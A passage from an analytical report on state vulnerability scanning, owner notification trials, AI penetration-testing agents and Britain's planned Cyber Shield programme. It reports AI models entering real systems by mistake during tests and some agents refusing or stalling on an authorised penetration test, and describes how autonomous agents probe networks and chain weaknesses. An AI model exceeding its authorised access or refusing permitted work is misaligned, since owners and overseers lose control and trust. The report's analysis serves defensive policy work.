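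This repair rate has no control group, so the effect of the warnings depends on how many owners would have acted anyway. If 9% would have, as in the German trial, the warnings caused about 690 of the 852 repairs. If 27% would have, as in the first eight days of the Heartbleed trial, they caused about 380. The comparison gets harder the longer an agency waits before counting, because the number of unprompted repairs grows.

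Some of the 852 may not be repairs. A device that stops responding counts as taken offline, but its owner may have planned to replace it long before CISA's warning.

There is also reason to think the warnings did more than these comparisons suggest. An owner who still has an unpatched server when ransomware gangs are known to be using the flaw is probably slower than average, so few such owners might have acted without a call. Patching of Heartbleed levelled off about two weeks after disclosure, with 2.4% of encrypted web servers still vulnerable, and people responsible for these remaining servers responded to the emails. CISA's regional staff also work with the owners they notify, which researchers sending thousands of emails could not do. The true effect could be large, but the published figure is not enough to establish that.

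The claim for Cyber Hygiene, the opt-in scanning service, is harder to interpret. Radesky and her colleagues write that participants typically reduce their "risk and exposure by 40%" within a year, and that most improve within 90 days. This compares the same organisations before and after they joined, and they chose when to join. An organisation may sign up because it has just hired a security manager, failed an audit or seen a neighbour attacked, and any of these would lead to repairs even without the scans. New members also start with a backlog and fix the easiest problems first. Organisations that never enrol, perhaps including the water company with one technician, might achieve much less if they received the same weekly report.

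The NCSC's count of Early Warning alerts covers only messages sent, so it doesn't show how many members acted on them. The agency could find out, because its national scan already tracks how quickly owners fix a flaw.

Either agency could run a controlled trial at little cost. Staff cannot telephone every owner on the first day, so some owners have to wait. If the agency called owners in random order, those still waiting would serve as the control group, as the second half did in the Heartbleed trial. Hospitals and water companies could still come first, with the order randomized within each priority group. Delay is risky when attackers are already using a flaw, and Çetin and colleagues agreed with the provider to limit the delay to 14 days. For the most urgent flaws, a few days would be enough, and the calls would probably take that long anyway.

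### What raises the repair rate

A warning must first reach somebody who can act on it. The German researchers had an unusual advantage because German law obliges almost every website to publish an address. Even so, three people looked up each site by hand, at about 75 seconds a site, and 48 of 1,337 emails and 153 of 2,660 letters still came back undelivered. Stock and colleagues used automated routes, and nearly all their messages were lost on the way.

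Li and colleagues found that owners made repairs faster when they were warned directly than when the warning went to a national CERT, a country's computer emergency response team, for forwarding. A state agency that passes lists of addresses to another public body should therefore expect fewer repairs than one that finds the owners itself. This supports the work Netcraft does through its industry contacts, and CISA's subpoena.

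In the German trial, 44% of the owners who received a letter had made the change after the first month, against 34% of those who received an email and 7% of the controls. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that letters also worked better than emails when German website operators were warned about a security flaw. But letters are slow, domestic postage for the German trial cost about €5,000, and 85% of the owners who answered its survey would have preferred an email. For a flaw that attackers will use within the week, a telephone call is probably a better way to get a busy owner's attention.

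Recipients have to believe the message too, and evidence seems to count for more than the sender's name. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed 24 people at hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Most judged a report by its technical content, such as logs or proof that the flaw could be exploited, and checked the website themselves. In the German trial, a university law group got more repairs than a university computer science group, but a private citizen did about as well as either. Many recipients checked that the message was real, and 32 contacted the senders to ask, often through an address or telephone number they had found independently. A warning service needs a staffed public telephone number for such checks.

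A service that relies on version checks can only infer a flaw, so it cannot easily give the hosting companies the proof they wanted. An exploit test would provide that proof, but it would go further into the owner's system.

Clear instructions help, though there is little evidence that better wording increases repairs. The German researchers gave owners a free web page where they could test their site, see the fault and test again after changing it. Nearly half of the warned owners used it, including 68% of those who fixed the problem. Users who fixed it typically did so about two hours after their first test. This does not prove that the tool caused the repairs, since the keenest owners were the most likely to try it. When Çetin and colleagues rewrote their provider's quarantine notice in plainer language with numbered steps, the repair rate rose from 88% to 92%, a difference that could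 be due to chance.

Telling owners about the consequences of not acting made the biggest measured difference. The German researchers sent messages that gave different reasons to act. After a month, 30% of owners had acted when the message mentioned only visitors' privacy, 43% when it mentioned the law, and 50% when it also mentioned fines. More than 60% acted after a letter from the law group that mentioned fines, compared with 18% after an email from the computer science group about privacy. Maass (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns*, a presentation of the same study, raised the question of whether mentioning fines causes recipients too much stress. Some owners threatened legal action or tried to bill the researchers for their time, though far more wrote to thank them.

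Quarantine combines a consequence with a notice that nobody can miss, and the trials don't show which of the two gets people to act. The provider's customers could end their quarantine without fixing anything, which suggests that seeing the notice mattered at least as much as being cut off. The method is also hard to extend. Çetin and colleagues point out that internet providers have little incentive to cut off paying customers. For the water company, quarantine could stop an engineer from reaching a pump at night.

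### Why owners leave a weakness in place

Some organisations that are warned about a vulnerable machine do not think it is theirs. Ethembabaoglu, van Wegberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpatchables*, examined the internet-facing systems of 322 Dutch municipalities, which register their addresses with a shared CERT so that it can warn them. They inferred flaws from version numbers, then interviewed 29 practitioners who looked after the systems of 54 municipalities. The scans were right about the flaws but much less reliable about who owned the machines. Of the 27 vulnerable machines that the CERT attributed to the interviewed municipalities, the IT departments accepted only nine as their responsibility. The departments also ran six vulnerable machines that the CERT could not warn them about because it did not know the machines were theirs.

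Many of the disputed machines probably belonged to other departments or outside suppliers. Departments had bought online services without telling the IT team, and suppliers often refused to let the municipality scan them. The CERT could easily read the IT team's silence as negligence when the team was receiving many warnings about other people's equipment. The water company would have the same problem with a gateway that its contractor controlled.

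The municipalities' staff accepted 15 machines as their own, and in nine cases they had not known that the machine was vulnerable, or even that it was still running. One practitioner, shown a system that the municipality was phasing out, said, "I'm actually surprised about this." Three other machines were waiting to be retired. The staff could not patch the remaining three, for instance because the flaw was in a product that only its supplier could update. The staff had not switched off any machine for security reasons, because their priority was to keep services running.

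Nearly all the interviewees already used vulnerability scanners, and municipalities with a security team had vulnerable machines about as often as those without one. The interviewees said they acted almost immediately when the national CERT rated a flaw high for both likelihood and damage, which obliges them to deal with it within a week. This is self-reported, but it fits the German finding that rules and deadlines get attention.

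Some recipients of a warning decide the repair is somebody else's job. The hosting companies in Stivala and colleagues' interviews usually acted quickly against phishing pages and malware, because these harm other people and break the company's rules. They considered a flaw that nobody had exploited yet the customer's responsibility and, at most, forwarded the warning. Cheap hosting contracts don't cover the time needed to fix such flaws, and one interviewee described a unit of about 50 people serving hundreds of thousands of clients. A repair could also break a customised website and make the company responsible for the damage, so some providers ask the customer to sign a waiver first. One web agency withheld updates to sell customers a new version.

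Netcraft sends Britain's Proactive Notifications. Some interviewees named it among the senders whose reports they trust and handle promptly, but it earned that trust by reporting phishing and malware. A report about an outdated login page may go into the slower queue and then be passed on to a customer who may not read it.

Some owners want to act but can't. If the water company's gateway is past its end of support, fixing the weakness means paying for a replacement. Lack of skill is as common an obstacle as lack of money. In the German survey, 54 owners who had not fixed their websites gave reasons. Twenty-two said they had not known about the problem, although the researchers had written to all of them, and 20 said they did not know how to solve it. Fewer said they had no time or did not consider it a priority. During the trial, 204 owners wrote or called with questions about the repair,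 and a few sent the researchers their web server password so they could fix it themselves "if it is that important to you".

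## What can AI scanning do that ordinary scanning cannot?

A conventional scanner sends prewritten requests and compares the replies with a list of known flaws. This is fast and cheap, and the operator knows in advance everything the scanner will send. But it can find only the flaws on its list, and it looks at each one separately.

An AI agent is given a goal, such as finding a way into a network, and a set of tools that often includes ordinary scanners. A language model reads a tool's output, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, runs a command to test it, and uses the result to choose the next command. It can repeat this for hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system named ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to other models, up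 to eight at a time in the study. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

Suppose the water company has now patched its gateway, so a version check finds nothing wrong. An agent might find the contractor's installation manual online and read that the contractor gives every gateway a support account named after the customer, with a standard initial password. The gateway's "forgotten password" form replies differently when a username exists, so the agent can use it to confirm that the account is still there. The agent then tries the standard password, which nobody has changed. None of these weaknesses has a CVE number. A scanner that noticed the form's behaviour would rate it as minor, and a login check that tried only the manufacturer's default password would not get in.

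The first two steps use what any visitor can see. The third is a login check, and if it succeeds, the agent is inside the system, whether or not anyone with authority agreed. A conventional scanner goes only as deep as its operator chose, while an agent goes deeper whenever that is the next useful step, unless its operator blocks it.

This flexibility makes advance checking harder. The probes in ordinary scanning are fixed, so a senior professional at the NCSC can check each one before the agency uses it. Nobody can check a command in advance if an agent writes it only after seeing the previous reply. The operator can restrict the agent's tools and the addresses it may contact. It can also have a person approve each command, but that would bring back much of the work that the agent saves.

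### Flaws in code and weaknesses in a network

AI can look for vulnerabilities in two places. One is the software itself. A model searches the source code for mistakes, which requires only a copy of the code and no access to anyone's system. If it finds one, the maker can issue a single patch that helps every user. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Firefox normally updates itself, so fixes can reach most users without anyone contacting them.

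The other place to find weaknesses is a particular organisation's network, where there may be a forgotten server, a password in a public file or a permission that somebody set too generously. The software's maker can't patch these because the software is working as designed. Only the network's owner can fix them, and somebody has to find the owner first. *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) points out that serious risks often come from several settings that look harmless individually, as with the water company's support account.

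A national scanning service searches networks. A government could pay for extensive code review without scanning any private systems, so a large number of flaws like Mozilla's is evidence for funding code review more than for scanning. But code review can also help scanning. The water company's gateway does not update itself, and each flaw that AI finds in the gateway's code gives a scanner one more thing to look for.

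How much AI has improved the search for flaws in code is disputed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to the organisations using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

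Epoch's best counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers but did not see it find any new kinds of flaw. Epoch concluded that the practical improvement was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both would be useful to a scanning agency, since the water company's technician has time for only a few problems.

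AI companies have since released stronger models, but it is still hard to tell how much of their results comes from a better model and how much from a bigger budget. Comparing old and new models on the same code with the same budget would answer the question, but in June Epoch knew of no suitable public benchmark.

### Simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses cyber ranges (simulated networks with many machines and an objective) to test how well AI models can attack whole networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The network was weakly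 defended, nobody was monitoring it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview initially failed on Cooling Tower, a test range built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office computers. A later version completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. This may be the more relevant result for a water company, since an intruder would have to cross the same kind of boundary between office computers and pump controllers.

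AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. The newest models then exceeded the faster trend as well.

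The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Its office, management and research computers belong to three separate groups, each with its own directory of accounts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines looks for signs of attack. AISI did not plant a way in. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but the model has no account there. It must recover the password hash of the research group's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and attackers on Windows networks can often use it in place of the password.

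AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised and tested attack techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

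*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the range had no staff or AI responding to alarms. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router configuration mistake also let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the outward-facing machines.

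Because of the router mistake, the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could get through the water company's gateway from the internet. It is better evidence about an internal scan, where the owner has already let the agent in. The lack of human defenders makes the range easier than a bank's network, but a company with one technician has nobody watching at night either. But Zero Energy is a small, tidy network without the old equipment that most organisations accumulate, and an agent's experiments are more likely to break something on old equipment.

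### Live networks

Lin and colleagues' experiment is a rare direct comparison of AI agents and professional testers on a working network.

 

Researchers asked ten security professionals and several AI agents to find vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers scored one of the agents, ARTEMIS, on its first ten hours. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It reported 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them valid, while the ten professionals together found 49 different ones. The other AI systems did worse than most of the professionals, and some refused the task or stalled.

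The version of the AI that came second cost $59 an hour, and a professional cost about $60. A weaker version cost $18 an hour and beat half of the professionals, but only 55% of its reports were valid. Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports. These agents used models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

One of the agent's mistakes would be embarrassing in a national service. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords worked on some systems because the servers had returned "200 OK", the standard code for success, but the login had failed and the servers were only sending it back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen this immediately. The agent also succeeded where people gave up, on an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page. None of the professionals found the flaw on it, but ARTEMIS used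 a command-line tool to get around this and exploited the server. Small organisations such as the water company tend to have equipment of that age.

Lin and colleagues watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any moment, and the university's IT staff also monitored the network. No agent went outside the permitted systems. An agency testing thousands of networks at once could not supervise each one so closely. In 2026, several AI companies' models entered real systems by mistake during tests.

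*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a copy of their research platform that held no real data. An AI agent with an ordinary researcher's access found a way to reach other people's work by chaining five steps. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150, and the whole project used under £1,000 of AI processing.

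The engineers' time was a larger cost. Asking a model to review the platform's source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but many of those were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. Some described choices the engineers had made deliberately. Only the most experienced staff could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time. Agents that tested their ideas on the running system gave more conclusive results. A state that scanned with AI would face the same choice between easily produced reports that need expert sorting and more intrusive tests that need less of it.

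The widest field use so far is Scan for Good, which the cloud security firm Wiz, a Google subsidiary, launched in September 2026 with help from Google DeepMind. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that the service is free and any infrastructure operator may apply. The AI examines public websites and applications where Wiz has authorisation. Wiz's researchers confirm each finding, going only far enough to show that the danger is real, and report it privately.

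Luttwak and Nagli, who work at Wiz, describe several findings. At a public rail operator, a leaked database contained administrators' active sessions, which would have let an intruder change routes, schedules and service announcements. A private hospital's appointment-booking site accepted unsafe file uploads, through which an intruder could take control of a server and see patients' clinical information. At a public hospital, anyone online could have controlled the mobile alert channel for the whole site. A national archive had left an administrator's key on a public web server, and anyone with the key could read, change or delete 8.8 million files.

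A version check would probably have missed all four, because none involves an out-of-date version number. A conventional scanner with the right test might have found the archive's key. An agent adds most when a finding takes more interpretation, such as working out that a leaked database gives control of a railway's timetable.

Luttwak and Nagli report that owners fixed hundreds of exposures because of the project. Wiz also helped the owners with repairs, which probably contributed as much to that number as the AI did. Luttwak and Nagli do not report how many organisations the project scanned, how many false alarms it raised or what it cost. Wiz also sells the AI tester it uses. The cases show that AI can find serious weaknesses in public services, but not how often it would do so across a whole country.

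The cost of an AI test depends on the target and on how much the agent has to achieve.

| Target | AI system | Result | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| University network, about 8,000 machines | ARTEMIS, stronger version | 9 valid reports out of 11 in ten hours | $944 for a 16-hour run |
| The same | ARTEMIS, cheaper version | 6 valid reports out of 11 in ten hours | $291 for a 16-hour run |
| Copy of AISI's research platform | One frontier model | A five-step route to other users' data | Under £150 |
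| Zero Energy range | GPT-6.2 Astra | Full success in 12 of 12 runs | $168 (median) |

None of these figures includes the cost of the people who set up the test, supervised it or checked the results. Dividing $944 by 8,000 machines gives about 12 cents a machine, but the agent looked closely at only a few of them. Spending $168 on each of 100,000 small organisations would cost roughly $16.8 million, which a national programme could afford, but checking the reports would probably cost more.

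Laboratory costs are lower still. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports a cost of $2.68 to $3.63 for each confirmed finding, compared with an estimated $1,200 to $2,400 for a junior human tester to cover the whole network. But the network was a practice lab full of deliberate weaknesses, and an agent would take longer to find each weakness on a real network.

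Agents also miss many vulnerabilities. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of AI testing agents, every configuration did, and those that found more tended to raise more false alarms. Running one agent three times nearly doubled the share of vulnerabilities it found, because each run took a different route. So if one AI scan found nothing, an agency could not tell the water company that it was safe.

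### How many warnings would be right?

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when most of the systems it scans are sound. Suppose an agency scans 100,000 systems, of which 1% (1,000) have a particular flaw. The scanner catches 95% of the vulnerable systems and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The agency sends 950 correct warnings and misses 50 vulnerable systems. It also sends 1,980 false warnings about the 99,000 sound systems, so only 32% of its 2,930 warnings are correct.

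In general, if *p* is the share of systems with the flaw, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags, then

share of warnings that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how common the flaw is. With the same scanner, 84% of warnings would be correct if 10% of systems had the flaw, but fewer than 5% would be if only 0.1% had it. An agency can therefore improve its warnings without AI by first working out which systems run the affected product. The NCSC's scanner already identifies the type of service before testing it.

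If each of the 1,980 owners who received a false alarm spent an hour checking it, the checks would add up to more than a year of one person's work. Those owners would also be less likely to believe the next warning.

An exploit test would remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the agency tests all 2,930 flagged systems, and the test confirms 90% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones.

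| | Scan only | Scan, then exploit test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 950 | 855 |
| False warnings | 1,980 | 20 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 32% | 98% |
| Vulnerable systems that get no warning | 50 | 145 |
| Systems that undergo an exploit test | 0 | 2,930 |

Almost every warning is now correct, but another 95 owners of vulnerable systems get no warning because the test failed, for example when a system has an unusual setting. The agency has also tried to break into 2,930 systems, about two-thirds of which were not vulnerable. If one test in a thousand stopped a device from working, these tests would disable about three devices, and testing all 100,000 systems without scanning first would disable about 100.

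AI could reduce the false alarms less intrusively. An agent could read the maker's release notes and notice that a patched product still shows its old version number. If that cut the rate of wrongly flagged systems from 2% to 0.1%, 91% of the warnings would be right without any exploit test. No published trial shows that an agent can do this across a whole country. The low false-alarm rate that Epoch AI describes for Mythos Preview came partly from the model's skill at building exploits, which is a more intrusive way to check.

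The agency could also warn the owner that the gateway appears vulnerable and offer to run an exploit test at an hour the owner picks. Many owners in the German privacy trial tested their own websites when they had a free tool for it, so some would probably accept. But this works only if the warning reaches them.

### From finding to fixing

Software contains many old mistakes that nobody has had time to look for. The NCSC calls this backlog technical debt and attributes it to companies preferring short-term gains to products that can withstand attack. In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse warns that AI can now exploit the backlog quickly and at scale. Makers will respond by issuing many patches in a short time, and every organisation that uses the software will have to install them.

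In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) quoted the NCSC in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* as saying that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using AI to exploit weaknesses that owners could already have fixed.

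AI makes weaknesses much easier to find, but installing a patch takes about as long as before. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch to make sure it won't crash their systems, and that many repairs require downtime. Suppose the water company's technician can fix ten weaknesses a month. If a conventional scan lists 30, 20 remain after a month. If an AI scan lists 60, 50 remain, and the company is safer only if the agent ranked the ten most dangerous first. Greenstein found that many owners were already behind before AI arrived.

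If an AI-written attack fails, the attacker can try another company, but a defender's failed repair may stop a pump. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview produced working Windows exploits for about $2,000 each, according to Axios. Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers can, for now, use AI more freely than defenders.

This imbalance may not last. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, an essay by a co-author of Epoch AI's review, predicts that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favour defenders, but expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because patches spread slowly. This is plausible for software whose makers search it thoroughly and whose users update it automatically, since attackers would have fewer flaws left to find. The owner of a gateway that its maker no longer supports would benefit little, because nobody will patch any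 flaw that AI finds in it.

Owners may have very little time to install a patch. If researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the software's maker releases a patch, attackers can work back from the patch to the flaw. Axios reports that Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws within hours.

In this invented case, AI would have worked as the optimists hope at the first stage, because the researchers found the flaw before criminals did and one patch covers every user. But somebody would still have to install the patch on each website or hosting server. A state scanner could find sites that display an old version number and warn their owners, and a version check would be enough for many sites. The warnings would take effect slowly, though, because many owners in the notification trials took days to act. A large organisation may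 have staff who can restrict a site within hours, but a company with one technician might not manage that over a weekend.

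## What AI scanning are governments building?

Britain plans to have AI agents do some of the repairs because too few people are available to install patches. Cyber Shield is a joint programme of the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of it does not exist yet. So far the government has set aside money for a first phase and finished one set of tests, in which AI models searched the source code of public services for flaws.

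### Red agents and blue agents

Security minister Dan Jarvis outlined the idea for a British AI-driven cyber defence programme in April 2026, and GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for it in May. According to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, the programme would protect sectors including energy, water, health care, transport and finance. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, and a colleague published the details in a blog post on 7 July.

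The plan is modelled on how companies test their own security, with a red team of people looking for a way in and a blue team trying to detect and stop them. Red and blue AI agents would divide the work in the same way, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026). Together they would find and fix weaknesses, contain break-ins and share what they learned, much faster than people could.

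At the water company, a red agent might find the contractor's support account with its unchanged password and pass this to a blue agent. The blue agent would disable the account, search the gateway's records for earlier logins and have the red agent try again. If it found a login from an unfamiliar address, it could end that session and send the address to agents at other water companies with the same contractor. No technician would have to read a report. But the contractor might need the account when a pump fails at two in the morning, and the blue agent would need that information or a person to consult.

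Such agents would go much further into a private network than today's services do. A red agent's work includes checking logins, testing exploits and running internal scans. A blue agent makes repairs and must also monitor the network continuously, which requires more access than an hour-long scan. The nearest existing service is Host Based Capability, a program that central government departments can install on their devices, but human analysts interpret the data it collects.

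### Six functions

SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the six functions the NCSC wants. The last column gives the closest equivalent in use or being tested.

| Function | What it would do | Closest thing today |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Make significant changes to live systems safely, and show why | Agents whose findings experts still have to check |
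| Federated agents | Let agents in different organisations identify, trust and work with one another | Announced only |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Find and fix weaknesses faster than people can | Discovery works in tests; repair without human involvement does not exist |
| Coordinated detection and response | Pass what one agent learns about an intruder to the others | Early Warning, which emails alerts to its members |
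| National-level scanning | Scan critical UK address ranges and combine the results | The NCSC's national scan, which uses conventional tools |
| National-level mitigation | Block known malicious domains and networks across the country | The Takedown service, which asks hosting companies to remove fraudulent sites |

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the NCSC acknowledges some functions "present challenges which will need significant progress in research to unlock". Reliability is probably the hardest of these challenges, because every function that changes a live system depends on it. An agent that repaired gateways correctly 99 times out of 100 would still break 100 of them in a programme covering 10,000 organisations. Explanations also matter, because a technician who finds the remote login broken needs to know what the agent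 changed in order to undo it.

"Federated" means that each organisation could have its own agents, which would cooperate without a central controller. This works only if an agent can verify who is contacting it. Otherwise, a criminal could pose as another company's blue agent and send a false warning that might cause the water company's agent to block that company's contractor.

The planned scan may also be narrower than the existing one. The NCSC already scans any internet-facing system hosted in the UK, whereas the July plan refers to critical address ranges. A large energy company may have its own block of addresses, but a small water company probably rents a single address from a broadband provider. A scan of critical ranges would miss the water company's gateway unless the NCSC knows that address.

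### Money and dates

In July the programme had no published budget. At the end of October the Chancellor announced £60 million for its first phase, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. The same package includes an AI centre in Manchester that the NCSC will run and the £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre.

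The national AI scanner may turn out to be the separately funded NERV, although the July plan put the search for weaknesses inside Cyber Shield. O'Sullivan describes Cyber Shield as a project for agents that detect and respond to threats, and NERV as the body that will find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy. The NCSC's one-line description of Cyber Shield in its Annual Review also mentions detection, analysis and response, but not scanning.

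Sixty million pounds is about £43 for each of Britain's 1.4 million businesses with employees, less than an hour of a professional tester's time costs. It is enough to develop the agents and try them in government and critical sectors, where the NCSC wants to start. The agency then hopes to move to what it calls commercially scalable solutions, which suggests that owners or their suppliers would eventually pay. The NCSC also expects the programme to benefit the British economy by encouraging innovation, which is a reasonable aim for a government but a separate one from helping the owner of the gateway.

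Keast-Butler said in May that the capability would be operational within five years, or by 2031. The July plan set out a "test, iterate, scale" approach but gave no dates. The NCSC expects a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware by 2028, about three years before the capability is due.

Ordinary maintenance may matter more in the years in between, because the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mostly to speed up and extend existing techniques (Burrows, 2026, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).

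### On whose authority?

News reports on the July plan differ on who would control the AI agents. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* describes agents running national operations "on behalf of the country". The Record describes agents working in critical infrastructure under the control of the organisations that own it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* gives a similar account. In teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*, organisations deploy standardised agents themselves, and the state's role is closer to approving tools than to operating them.

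According to Computer Weekly's fuller account, the agents would be able to act for the UK "or under the control and authority of individual organisations". This makes sense if the arrangement varies by function. The state can arrange for internet providers to block a malicious domain without entering the water company's network, but an agent that changes the gateway's settings has to be inside it. The published descriptions do not specify which functions would fall under which arrangement, which is the most important detail for a private owner.

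The word "owner" is also ambiguous. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that system owners would authorise an agent's changes, but also that agents would work under the control of "their owners", which could mean the agents' owners. If the contractor supplied the agent that looks after the gateway, the system's owner and the agent's owner would be different companies with different interests.

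Computer Weekly adds that owners, government bodies or regulators might set the limits within which agents work. A regulator could protect the company by barring agents from pump controllers. It could also require agents to install urgent patches within three days, whatever the company prefers. Automatic repair would then rest on legal power instead of the company's consent, even though the company still nominally controlled the agent.

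### Trying the models on government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, has already tried frontier models on the government's own software. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to search code that the government had published. GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, and specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute worked with them.

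One team passed each project through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's work. In one case the agent lowered the severity of a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism existed. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. A different team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the ranked results to a model as leads. The model read the code behind each lead, tried to combine separate weaknesses into a route an attacker could follow, and then checked whether each finding was viable. A third department wrote five sets of reusable instructions so that different staff could run the same audit on hundreds of services.

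The teams reported 407 findings. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider skip a login, read data or run commands on a government machine. Others were already known, and existing protections dealt with them. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One critical flaw was in a digital service whose code was on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss software. Programmers can propose changes to the code there, and GitHub can run automatic tasks in response. GitHub normally limits what those tasks can do when a stranger proposes the change, but those limits did not apply to tasks triggered by comments. This project had a task that ran when anybody posted a specially structured comment on a proposal. The task copied text from the comment into a command and ran it, so a stranger could have run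 commands on GitHub's machine by typing them into a comment. The stranger might then have stolen the digital keys that the task used and altered the service's code. Checking version numbers would not have revealed the flaw, because it came from how the project had connected its parts.

The AI processing cost £13,000, or about £32 a finding. This excludes staff time, and the case study does not give the share of findings that were false alarms or already known. If each finding had taken an expert one hour to check at £45 an hour, that would have cost about £18,300, more than the AI processing. GC3 reports that agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. Badly planned runs wasted money on unimportant code, and weak filtering left security staff to sort the findings.

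GC3 also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. With a well-designed process, many models near the frontier did about equally well at searching code. This is relevant to the dispute over how much recent progress comes from better models and how much from bigger budgets, but the sessions were a practical exercise, not a controlled comparison. If the conclusion is right, a government could use a cheaper model and spend more on the people who check its work.

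These tests provide little evidence about scanning private networks, because the models read public code that the departments had reviewed before publishing. A water company's risks are more likely to lie in its passwords, settings and forgotten machines. GC3 plans a second phase with more departments, more models and unpublished government code. That will be closer to an internal scan, because it needs access that only the owner can give. It may also raise the question of whether to share unpublished code with AI companies. GC3 could share the published code after little extra review.

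### What practitioners doubt

The security specialists quoted in the press in July mostly welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that British organisations were ready for it. They work for companies that sell security products or services, and some of their complaints match what those companies sell. Other complaints have independent support.

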